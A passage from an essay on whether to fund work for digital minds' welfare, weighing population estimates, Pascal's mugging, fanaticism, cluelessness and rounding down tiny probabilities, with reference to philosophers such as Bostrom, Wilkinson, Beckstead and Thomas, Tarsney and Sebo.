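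We can't multiply the 10^58 by some of these advantages. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain completes a century of experience in a thousandth of the time, but it still uses 10^27 operations, so Bostrom's total already includes the gain from speed. More intense experience would justify a further multiplier, unless it takes proportionally more computation. Most experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total in the first ten years.

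The survey's forecast that digital minds would overtake humanity in combined welfare capacity five to ten years after the first one arrives is based on median answers. These were one year to match a thousand humans, two years to match a million, five to match a billion and ten to match a trillion, which implies tenfold growth a year, on average, for nine years. The survey report's supporting argument is that a trillion minds, at 10^15 operations per second each, would need 10^27 in total, and that effective computing power for AI already grows more than tenfold a year. But the mean answer for matching a trillion humans was nearly 500 years, even excluding people who answered "never", because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or millennia. One respondent found it "near impossible to put numbers" on anything after the first five years.

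Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts any AI system that shows enough of certain traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, which are easier to observe than whether it feels anything. In this report for Rethink Priorities, he predicts hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty spanning several powers of ten. The report's abstract gives a lower figure for 2050, hundreds of millions. He expects demand to be the limit, since there will probably be enough chips for most of the digital minds that people want. In the typical case, most would be virtual friends, assistants and game characters, whose number depends on how many humans there are to use them.

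### Capacity and population

Shiller's finding about demand matters for the cosmic totals because Bostrom and Newberry calculate them from supply alone. A civilisation with the energy of 10^20 stars might use nearly all of its computers for work that involves no experience, or might leave most of the stars unused. Readers of *How big is the cosmic endowment* add that alien civilisations may claim much of the space first, and that our descendants may have better uses for computers than simulating humans. Even huge corrections of this kind could make little difference, because 10^58 lives would still be 10^46 if only a trillionth of the computing power went to minds.

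It is also unclear what counts as one mind. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred minds, because that is how many the users meet, but someone who counted models would get one. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting operations, but he has to assume that each 10^27 operations of the right kind produce a separate life. He and Shulman acknowledge elsewhere that an exact copy of a mind might be another instance of the same person instead of a new one. If a thousand identical copies running in step share a single experience, the number of lives on the same hardware is a thousand times smaller.

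The inputs are guesses, and they are correlated. If interstellar travel proves impossible, for example, the estimate loses the other stars, their energy and the very long duration all at once. This correlation can raise the expected population. Suppose that each of five inputs is equally likely to be ten times larger or ten times smaller than the guess. If they vary independently, the average total is about 3,300 times the original figure. If they all vary together, the total is equally likely to be 100,000 times smaller or 100,000 times larger, and the average is about 50,000 times the original. Correlation makes both very small and very large populations more likely, and the average mainly reflects the very large ones.

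The same thing happens when someone averages over whole scenarios. Suppose a person gives a 99% credence to a future with 10^10 digital minds and a 1% credence to a future with 10^58. The expected number is

0.99 × 10^10 + 0.01 × 10^58 ≈ 10^56

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^58 minds and a 99% chance of one with about 10^10. The expected number of minds is then about 10^56, almost all of it from the larger scenario. Making the smaller population a thousand times larger, or reducing it to zero, would not change the first forty digits of that number. Lowering the probability of the larger scenario from 1% to one in a billion billion would still leave an expected 10^40 minds. The two scenarios would contribute equally only if that probability fell to about 10^-48.

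This makes Newberry's main estimate puzzling. He expects about 10^30 future lives on average, but he also estimates that a universe full of digital people would hold 10^54. The average can be as low as 10^30 only if the chance of that outcome is below 10^-24, yet Newberry elsewhere calls it overconfident to dismiss space settlement. His sceptical reader avoids the problem by giving every outcome beyond the Solar System a probability of exactly zero. Shiller's estimate covers just a few decades, but its expected number also depends on unlikely futures, in which there are many simulated people and automated office workers. His typical future contains mostly digital companions.

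The arithmetic is valid, and a future with 10^58 minds would matter enormously if it came about. But a 1% chance of that future is enough to make the expected population 10^56, even if the real number will almost certainly be 10^10 or less.

### Discounting an unreliable estimate

Economists often give benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 2 × 10^-44 of a present one, and the population of the far future would hardly matter. But a person's suffering doesn't seem to matter less because it happens later, and *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that most philosophers oppose this kind of discounting.

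Discounting an estimate because it is unreliable is easier to defend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a sensible diner assumes the restaurant is closer to average than they suggest. Karnofsky wants donors to treat estimates of a charity's value the same way, starting with a prior (a view of how much good such projects usually do) and adjusting it only as far as a new estimate's reliability justifies.

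If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. He gives the prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and supposes that a mugger's claim of X is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as the claim rises above 1. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Under the seemingly cautious assumption that the mugger has a fixed 99.99% chance of being wrong, the value would still grow with the claim.

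Projects differ so much in how much good they do that it makes more sense to work in powers of ten, as Karnofsky says one can. Take the foundation's digital minds grant from earlier, with its estimated benefit of ten million lives, or 10^7. Suppose that experience suggests such grants usually save about 100 lives, give or take a factor of ten, so the prior has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is 7, with an error of 3, which means that it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The adjusted figure is

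(2/1 + 7/9) ÷ (1/1 + 1/9) = 2.5

so the median benefit is 10^2.5, or about 316 lives. The mean is higher, because errors upwards add more lives than errors downwards remove. For a bell curve in powers of ten, the mean exceeds the median by about 1.15 powers of ten per unit of variance. The variance here is 0.9, so the mean is about 10^3.54, or 3,400 lives, instead of ten million.

The grant's expected value is still higher than that of surely saving 200 people, but by a factor of 17 instead of 50,000. Most of that remaining value comes from the prior, which had a mean of about 1,400 lives before anyone made an estimate. If experience suggested that such grants usually save one life instead of 100, the adjusted mean would be about 54 lives, fewer than the 200 saved by the sure grant.

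The result depends even more on the shape of the prior. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, very large benefits are less surprising, and the adjusted mean is about five million lives. If we instead keep the original prior but give 1% credence to a wider one with a standard deviation of 3, the tail becomes heavier. The median hardly moves, but the mean rises to about 60 million lives, more than the estimate the adjustment was supposed to shrink. The adjustment therefore controls enormous estimates only for someone who is nearly certain that enormous benefits don't occur.

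Karnofsky admits that he can't state the right prior and relies on intuition from experience. Critics replied that nobody's experience includes effects that last longer than a human lifetime, and that estimators have often allowed for their own doubts already, so a further discount may count the same doubts twice. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, agreed with adjusting estimates but objected that a bell curve in powers of ten is the wrong shape for cases like the mugging. Such a curve also can't represent projects that do harm. Karnofsky's method gives a good reason not to take the ten million literally, but it can't provide a trustworthy replacement.

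### A penalty on unusual influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason for doubt in response to the original mugging. If the fate of N people depends on one person, at most about one in N people can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that you are that person should therefore be at most about 1/N. This "leverage penalty" grows in proportion to the number of people the mugger says are at stake, so the expected number of victims never gets much above one.

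The penalty seems at first to remove the population multiplier for digital minds completely. Suppose that 10^20 digital minds will depend on the choices of the 10^10 people alive now. Each person alive now would then influence 10^10 minds on average. But only about one in 10^10 of the people and minds in this history lives early enough to have such influence, so the penalty cancels the gain, whatever the population size.

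But the penalty is only a starting probability, and evidence can overcome it. We can see that humanity still lives on one planet and has not yet filled space with computers, but we can't see whether a vast population will follow. Treating our early position as evidence that it won't relies on the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we would be surprisingly early if almost everyone were still to come. Newberry points out that this reasoning is highly contested. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for a history with more people in it, which exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument.

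The penalty fits better when a donor claims special influence for one grant. Millions of people will make decisions that affect digital minds, and few of those decisions can determine the overall outcome. A donor who thinks their grant will do so therefore needs evidence that sets it apart from the rest.

Even the Doomsday Argument doesn't make the expected population small. Newberry, following Ord, notes that it implies a distribution with an infinite mean. A population ten times larger is about ten times less likely, so each further power of ten adds about the same amount to the average, which grows without bound unless there is a physical limit on population size.

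### When the future has no expected value

The problem gets worse if the future could be very bad as well as very good. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the future's expected value may then be undefined. He imagines civilisation spreading into clusters that the expansion of space separates for good, so that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The clusters' combined lifespan is then finite, but one a hundred times longer is only about ten times less likely. Averaging gives infinity for the good futures and minus infinity for the bad ones, and the sum of the two is undefined.

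Any credence above zero in this model makes the expected value of every option undefined. Expected value theory then no longer implies that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with the same prospects are equally good choices.

A firm physical limit would prevent this, because the average over any range with an upper limit is finite. One reader of Bostrom's passage cites an upper bound of 1.35 × 10^120 operations, which would allow about 10^93 lives at Bostrom's rate. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that growth has to stop, since physicists have not ruled out, for instance, creating new universes. His argument therefore lets a very small credence in an extreme scenario determine the whole calculation, just as the 1% credence in 10^58 minds did. Some people will see this as a reason to distrust expected values here. A limit on value itself would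 also remove the problem.

Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory by arranging the possible outcomes from worst to best, cutting an equal sliver of probability from each end, averaging the rest, and finding the value the average approaches as the slivers shrink to nothing. This restores the ordinary verdicts about the child and the cereals. But if his model is roughly right, it also implies that any increase in the chance that future lives go well, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people today. The foundation should then choose the digital minds grant however small its influence, provided that it makes a good future more likely overall. The extension also has a theoretical drawback, because mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, can change their ranking.

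### Doubt about whether the work helps

We can't easily establish that the grant makes a good future more likely. Mogensen retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who as a boy saved another boy, by his account Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Most of an action's effects lie far in the future, where nobody can trace them, so we may have no idea which of two actions has the better consequences overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

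Mogensen thinks we can't simply assume that unknown good and bad effects are equally likely and cancel out, because we often have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, distributing bednets against malaria might increase or reduce the population, and either change might be good or bad. He argues that in such cases it can be reasonable to hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He defends the maximality rule, under which you should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Under this rule, someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over paying for sick children's wishes.

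The foundation's digital minds grant is such a case, because a small change in the chance of harm turned an expected gain of a million lives into an expected loss of a million. If the evidence is consistent with both estimates, the maximality rule ranks the grant neither above nor below saving 200 people.

Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided over whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, though they leaned slightly in favour. A moratorium could give people time to prepare, but it could also delay the first digital minds until more is at stake. The respondents also disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good on balance. Preventing those lives could be the best thing anyone ever did if they would be miserable, or among the worst if they would be happy.

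Cluelessness doesn't favour the sure grant either. The 200 people it saves will have children, use resources and vote, and the far-future effects are just as hard to trace. The maximality rule lets the foundation choose either grant. Mogensen admits that the rule is awkward because, with three or more options, it can permit one that isn't best under any probability assignment in the set. Supporters of the digital minds grant would need to show that it does more good than harm on every reasonable set of numbers to get a definite recommendation for it. Research into which systems can suffer seems a better candidate than a campaign for a particular law, because people can use the findings whichever policy turns out to be right. But they could also help someone who wanted to build minds that suffer.

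## Is it irrational to refuse a tiny chance of an enormous benefit?

Even if the foundation trusts its figures and is satisfied that the digital minds grant does more good than harm, it still has to decide whether to give up the certainty of saving 200 lives for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of helping 10^20 minds. Nobody has shown that refusing is irrational. But anyone who refuses such gambles on principle, or who always accepts them, has to reject something that seems obviously true.

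Many people refuse such gambles because accepting seems absurd. Wilkinson gives this intuition little weight, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the intuition, but they don't show that the gamble is worth taking.

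### The devil's deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then keeps offering new tickets, each with ten times as many years as the last and a 0.1% lower chance of working.

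| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good because it multiplies the payoff by ten and barely changes the risk. But after 10,000 trades the ticket has only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of working, and the person in the story makes 50,000 trades and dies that night.

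Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. On a timid theory, one may refuse at least one of the trades, because at some point no increase in the payoff makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. On a reckless theory, one should give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, so every trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

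There is no fourth option. If a large enough payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability, then each ticket in a series can be better than the one before it, even as the probability of winning falls arbitrarily close to zero. By transitivity, the final ticket is better than the first.

Wilkinson uses the same reasoning for saving lives. Saving 10 billion strangers with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. Saving vastly more with a probability of 0.999999^2 seems better still, and so on down to any probability above zero. The argument requires transitivity and a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed proportion by which one can always reduce the probability of success, provided the payoff grows enough to compensate.

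Each cut has to reduce the chance of success by the same proportion. If someone accepted a cut of 0.1%, then only 0.01%, then only 0.001%, and so on, the chance would stay above 99.8% no matter how many cuts they accepted. Wilkinson admits that some readers will find it easier to reject Minimal Trade-Offs than to accept fanaticism, so he doesn't rely on this argument alone.

### The cost of refusing

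Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show what a timid theory can require. Someone has a 10% chance of drawing the golden ticket, and if they do, a machine saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might say that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, would be no better. They could then swap the machine for one that saves 10,000 lives when it works but fails 1% of the time, and saves 999 lives when it fails. This is surely an improvement, since it gives a 9.9% chance of saving 9,000 more people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. The next machine saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with a probability of 9.9% and nobody otherwise. The timid person holds that this is no better than the original, so they have to reject one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

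Wilkinson presents a related dilemma. Suppose the foundation won't give up saving 200 people for certain to take a 10^-13 chance of saving others, no matter how many people it might save. Suppose it would, however, give up saving one person for a 10^-13 chance of saving some number V. Then multiplying everything at stake by 200 changes its ranking, since it doesn't prefer a 10^-13 chance of saving 200 × V people to saving 200 for certain, although each extra life matters as much as the first.

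If the foundation wouldn't give up even one life, or any smaller sure benefit, it must instead accept that there are two probabilities between 10^-13 and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, such that the slightly higher chance of a trivial benefit is at least as good as the slightly lower chance of saving 10^100 lives. This answer fits theories that round small probabilities down to zero, while the first answer fits theories that put a ceiling on value.

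A timid person's choice can also depend on events that nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between a tiny chance of creating a few lives and a chance a trillion times higher of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems clearly better, but a timid theory can imply that it isn't if people in another galaxy might exist whatever we do. The total number of lives may then, with enough probability, already be so large that adding to it hardly matters.

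Wilkinson develops a similar objection using ancient history. Suppose someone who cares about the total value of all of history refuses to swap a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. They are also very unsure how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley, so the total is uncertain whichever option they choose. If this uncertainty is wide enough, the sure benefit hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular total, while the gamble adds a small chance of exceeding almost all of them. The gamble is then at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so even a very cautious person should prefer it.

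Now suppose years of archaeology could reveal exactly how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever the archaeologists found, this person would go back to refusing the gamble, because the uncertainty would be gone. So they should take the gamble today even though they know they would reject it if they learned more. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection, and he thinks this implication is worse than fanaticism.

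But the uncertainty has to be enormous. Wilkinson's example uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose width must be at least the sure benefit divided by the probability of winning. For the foundation that is 200 ÷ 10^-13, or 2 × 10^15 lives. Someone this uncertain would see at most a 50% chance that the true total was within 2 × 10^15 lives of their best guess. Nobody is that unsure about the Bronze Age, since only about 10^11 humans have ever lived. Wilkinson accepts that people may know enough history to avoid the problem in practice. But the same argument applies to life on other planets, where uncertainty on that scale is much more plausible.

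### The cost of accepting

Accepting every such gamble leads to a similar inconsistency. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite, but the gamble always saves a finite number of people. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore prefer the gamble to any result it could produce.

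Suppose this person has a ticket for one such gamble, and a friend has an equally good ticket for another. However many the first ticket turns out to save, its owner will then prefer the friend's ticket, whose result is still unknown. The owner knows in advance that they will want to swap, but has no reason to swap now. The cautious person in the Indology Objection is in a very similar position.

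Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this problem, including those that don't use expected value. On any reckless theory, a gamble's payoffs can grow so fast that the gamble is better than each of its possible results.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell uses this kind of conflict against both the argument about distant galaxies and the Indology Objection. The first relies on the principle that things we can't affect shouldn't change how we rank our options, and the second on the principle that we shouldn't make choices we know we would reverse whatever we learned. Both principles sound right, but Russell argues that their general forms are inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can't use them to support it. Restricted versions can still support fanaticism, but they need extra assumptions, and Russell finds all the consistent positions very strange.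 In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the premises of the argument from ancient history against Russell and Zachary Goodsell, and maintains that the argument remains compelling.

Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If some finite payoff at a tiny probability is better than a sure benefit, an infinite payoff at that probability must be better too. Any chance of an infinite payoff therefore outranks every finite benefit. This is a serious problem for anyone whose reason for supporting digital minds work is that they accept all gambles of this kind. The foundation's grant might help 10^20 minds, but the positronium research in Dyson's Wager might create infinitely many, so the foundation would have to fund that research instead, however unlikely it was to succeed.

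Some philosophers would treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, weighting each theory's values by one's credence in it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who does this and has any credence in recklessness has to act recklessly, because the enormous values in the reckless theory make up for the low credence.

The third option is to give up transitivity. Someone could then think each of the devil's trades is an improvement but still prefer the first ticket to the last. After 50,000 trades, they would pay to get the first ticket back. They would then be willing to make the same trades again, so the devil could charge them a fee each time.

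### Allowing for mistakes about tiny probabilities

The mugger may succeed only because his victims misjudge tiny probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Russell tests this idea in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to plan for the mistakes he might make at the next mugging. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^-20 chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The true chance that a mugger is honest is then about 5 × 10^-17 on average, whatever Pascal's impression of him.

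To make the deal look 50% better than fair, a mugger who seems more honest to Pascal offers him 1.5 × 10^16 happy days for a wallet worth one. That offer is really worth only 0.75 days. A mugger who seems less honest has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days to make the deal look equally good, and that offer is really worth about 7,500 days. So Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest.

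An unusually low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so Pascal should correct it upwards. This correction gives him no general reason to refuse. Even a large downward correction would be finite, so the mugger could overcome it with a bigger promise.

Russell argues that donors choosing between bednets and speculative projects should also correct for the mistakes they are likely to make. Nobody can enlarge the future's population at will to overcome that correction, the way Pascal's mugger can raise his offer. So a donor might have good reason to reject a particular speculative project even if some large enough payoff would justify it.

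### Many small changes

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that the dispute usually concerns an unrealistic choice. In the standard example, the great benefit is impossible unless someone takes the gamble. In an election, by contrast, a candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without your vote and a very slightly higher chance with it. Similarly, digital minds may well be treated decently even if the foundation does nothing. If the chance of good treatment is 50% without the grant, the grant might raise it to 50.0000000001%, so only the increase is tiny.

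People who find the original gamble absurd usually find this one absurd too. They would prefer a sure benefit to such a small change, however much was at stake. Tarsney argues that nobody can follow this intuition in every case without giving up one of three plausible principles. The first is that preferences shouldn't be circular. The second is a weak dominance principle, roughly that one shouldn't prefer an option that is sure to turn out worse. The third is that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible.

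A simplified case shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that 10^20 digital minds will certainly exist and be sentient, and that a trillion foundations can each either save 200 people for certain or raise the chance that all the digital minds are treated well by one in a trillion. If they all choose the sure benefit, they save 200 trillion people, but the digital minds are certain to be treated badly. If they all choose to raise the chance, the digital minds are certain to be treated well, which helps 500,000 times as many individuals. The second result is clearly better. But someone who always prefers the sure benefit would tell every foundation to save the 200 people, however many others had already chosen to raise the chance.

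Wilkinson makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that maximising expected value pays off over many gambles, but that one life is too short for very unlikely ones to pay off. Wilkinson accepts that this matters for a person's own interests, but replies that countless people make choices in moral matters, and that if all of them accept good gambles, some will win.

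This reply is less convincing for digital minds, because the gambles are not independent. If digital systems can't feel anything, every grant meant to help them fails, no matter how many there are. The case of the trillion foundations also assumes that their small changes add up to certainty, but the whole field may have only a small chance of affecting the outcome, however many people contribute.

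Tarsney recommends a middle position that lets people leave some options unranked, rather than concluding that everyone must be a fanatic. A positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more controversial premises, including the claim that for any two options, one must either prefer one of them or be indifferent. On the middle position, the foundation need not rank the digital minds grant against the 200 lives. It could rationally refuse the grant, and another foundation could rationally accept it.

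### Minds that probably feel nothing

The minds in most of these examples would certainly be able to feel if they existed. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) considers enormous populations that may feel nothing. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which the right action produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

The title is a pun on the repugnant conclusion, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit described. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each have almost twice as much in total as one million people with a million units each. If we keep doubling the population and taking away one unit per person, we end up preferring a gigantic population with one unit each. Sebo's version replaces most of the people with insects. Utilitarians who had to choose between creating humans and creating ants should choose the ants if the ants would have more pleasure in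 total, all else equal.

Sebo calls the version of Pascal's mugging with doubtful sentience "Pascal's bugging". In this version, a population takes priority because it is so large, even though its members probably feel nothing and would feel very little if they felt anything. Microbes, for example, certainly exist but probably can't feel. In the original mugging, the beneficiaries' ability to feel isn't in doubt, but they probably don't exist. We don't know whether future digital minds will exist or whether they could feel.

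Sebo says the real test is beings whose chance of sentience may be as low as 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, rather than beings with more than a 10% chance. Many people would already take precautions at 10%, but at one in a hundred million only the size of the population could justify giving it priority.

His best candidates on Earth are nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. He cites an estimate that Earth has 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, possibly most of them in nematodes, which would mean at least about 10^20 nematodes. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sentience and, if sentient, a millionth of a human's capacity for welfare. Together they would count as much as a million humans, far fewer than the eight billion alive. But 10^20 digital minds with the same chance of sentience and a full human capacity for welfare would count as much as a trillion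 humans.

Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem wrong, and that people would probably recoil from these even if they were correct, because people favour their own interests and species and struggle to grasp large numbers. He acknowledges that others may prefer to give up part of utilitarianism, or the rule that even the smallest probabilities count.

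In practice, Sebo expects several limits. We know little about how to help insects, and since most of them die young, we can't easily ensure that their lives are good on balance. We could ignore microbes if we had no knowledge of how to help them and no power to do it, but having only a little of each might not excuse us. Humanity's survival also matters, because without it nobody may ever spread happy minds beyond Earth. Sebo adds that utilitarians should respect rights and relationships in everyday decisions, because doing so usually leads to better results.

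These limits protect humans mainly for now. Sebo imagines that utilitarians might eventually fill space with solar-powered networks of artificial minds, which could be more numerous and better off than biological ones. The designers of these minds wouldn't have to let them die at anything like the rate that young insects do.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, ask whether such moderate advice is consistent with the principles behind it. They review Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle*, which treats four claims as possibly true: insects and AI systems matter morally, all beings that matter have an equal stake in life, the value of their lives adds up, and equal interests count equally whatever the species, material or century. Each claim could be plausible on its own even if the four together are not. But anyone who accepts all four seems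 to have to steer a runaway trolley away from two ants and towards a human stranger.

Two chapter titles in Sebo's book suggest that if a being might matter, or if we might be affecting it, we should assume so. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means this literally, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. Sebo says he is allowed to neglect the microbes in his own body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear what entitles him to say so.

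They also ask what it would be like for humans to live mainly to serve other beings, as Sebo thinks may one day be required. In one scenario, server farms cover the planet, humans are their janitors and maintenance workers, and there is a 1% chance that the servers host a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs. The expected number of happy AIs is a trillion, more than a hundred times the present human population. A 1% chance isn't tiny, so a rule against betting on tiny chances wouldn't avoid the conclusion that humans should live this way. It also wouldn't avoid the original choice between humans and ants, which doesn't depend on a small probability. To avoid either, one has to deny that a machine's or an insect's pleasure counts as much as a human's, or that pleasures simply add up.

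Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain ethical principles are right, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. One is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would rather reject or qualify the principles. Sebo is right that bias could explain why giving humanity so much less priority seems absurd. But the principles also rest on intuitions, such as the judgement that saving ten lives is better than saving one, and people formed those intuitions by thinking about numbers much smaller than 10^20.

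## May very small probabilities be treated as zero?

The foundation could refuse the digital minds grant on the ground that very small probabilities should count as zero in decisions. Philosophers call this policy rounding down, or Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a billion, the foundation would reject a single grant but might accept a million such grants taken together, so its decision depends heavily on whether it should judge the grant in isolation.

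### From a coin game to a threshold

Rounding down began as a response to the St. Petersburg game, which the previous section described with lives as prizes. The usual version pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but the player wins $4 or less three-quarters of the time, and few people would pay much to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who invented the game, suggested in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

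Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it after Bernoulli. He thinks people ought to round very small probabilities down to zero, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who defended the idea in 2014, holds only that they may. Monton would pay $50 for the St. Petersburg game. Since each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value, he must be counting the 50 shortest games and ignoring the rest. His threshold therefore lies between about one in a quadrillion, the chance that the first heads comes on flip 50, and about one in two quadrillion, the chance that it comes on flip 51. Lowering the threshold to 10^-30 would raise the price only to $99, as Hayley Clatterbuck notes in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*.

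Earlier writers chose much higher thresholds, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces to mortality tables. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within a day, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

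These thresholds lead to different conclusions about digital minds. The foundation's grant has a 10^-12 chance of influence. Multiplying by the 0.1 credence in sentience gives a 10^-13 chance that it helps anyone. If a million such grants each add their own small chance, together they have about a 10^-6 chance of influence and a 10^-7 chance of helping anyone. By comparison, the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue had a 10^-16 chance of keeping his word.

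| Threshold | One grant | A million grants | The mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| 1 in a billion | ignore | count | ignore |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | count | count | ignore |

Monton's own threshold therefore implies that Pascal should keep his wallet but the foundation should make the grant. The credence in sentience is above every threshold in the table, so anyone who wants to reject the grant by rounding down has to treat the small chance of influence as zero.

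### Outcomes, tails and differences

There are several ways to round down. Naive discounting, as Kosonen calls it, ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge maximum. If the maximum is ten billion, the player risks one dollar and wins about five billion on average. But each amount has a chance of only about one in ten billion, so naive discounting with a threshold of one in a billion ignores every possible outcome.

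Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and cuts off only the two ends. In Pruss's game, it removes roughly the ten lowest and ten highest amounts. Stochastic discounting keeps the highest amounts but treats them all as equal to the largest amount the player has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of matching or beating.

Naive discounting can also rank an improved option below the original. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and a ticket has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. An improved ticket has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. Naive discounting ignores the $100 prize on both tickets and rescales the remaining probabilities, so it values the original at $5.05 and the improved ticket at $5. Stochastic discounting values both tickets at $5.10, because each has a 51% chance of at least $10, and then breaks the tie in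 favour of the improved ticket because it has a better chance of $100.

Even these better versions may not give the foundation a reason to refuse the grant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society will treat digital minds well whatever the foundation does. With a credence of 0.1 in sentience, a future full of happy digital minds then has a probability of 5%. That future is too probable to be discounted as part of the tail, so the grant's tiny addition to its probability still counts in full, and the grant comes out ahead by the same factor of 50,000 as before.

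To reject the grant, the foundation has to round down to zero the chance that its own money makes the difference, which means comparing each option with doing nothing. Kosonen shows that rules of this kind sometimes favour one option even though another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Someone who rounds down can also pay two fees only to end up where they started. Suppose a donor has set aside money to spend only if researchers establish that digital minds are sentient, which has a 10% chance. If they do, spending the money on digital minds would have a five-in-a-billion chance of success. For now the overall chance is five in ten billion, which is below the donor's threshold for rounding down to zero, so they pay a small fee to reserve the money for malaria instead. If researchers then establish sentience, the chance rises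 above the threshold and the donor pays a second fee to switch back. Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation a serious difficulty for every plausible version of the view. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is less worried about such problems in general. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism trouble only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining difficulties too.

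### The asteroid and other objections

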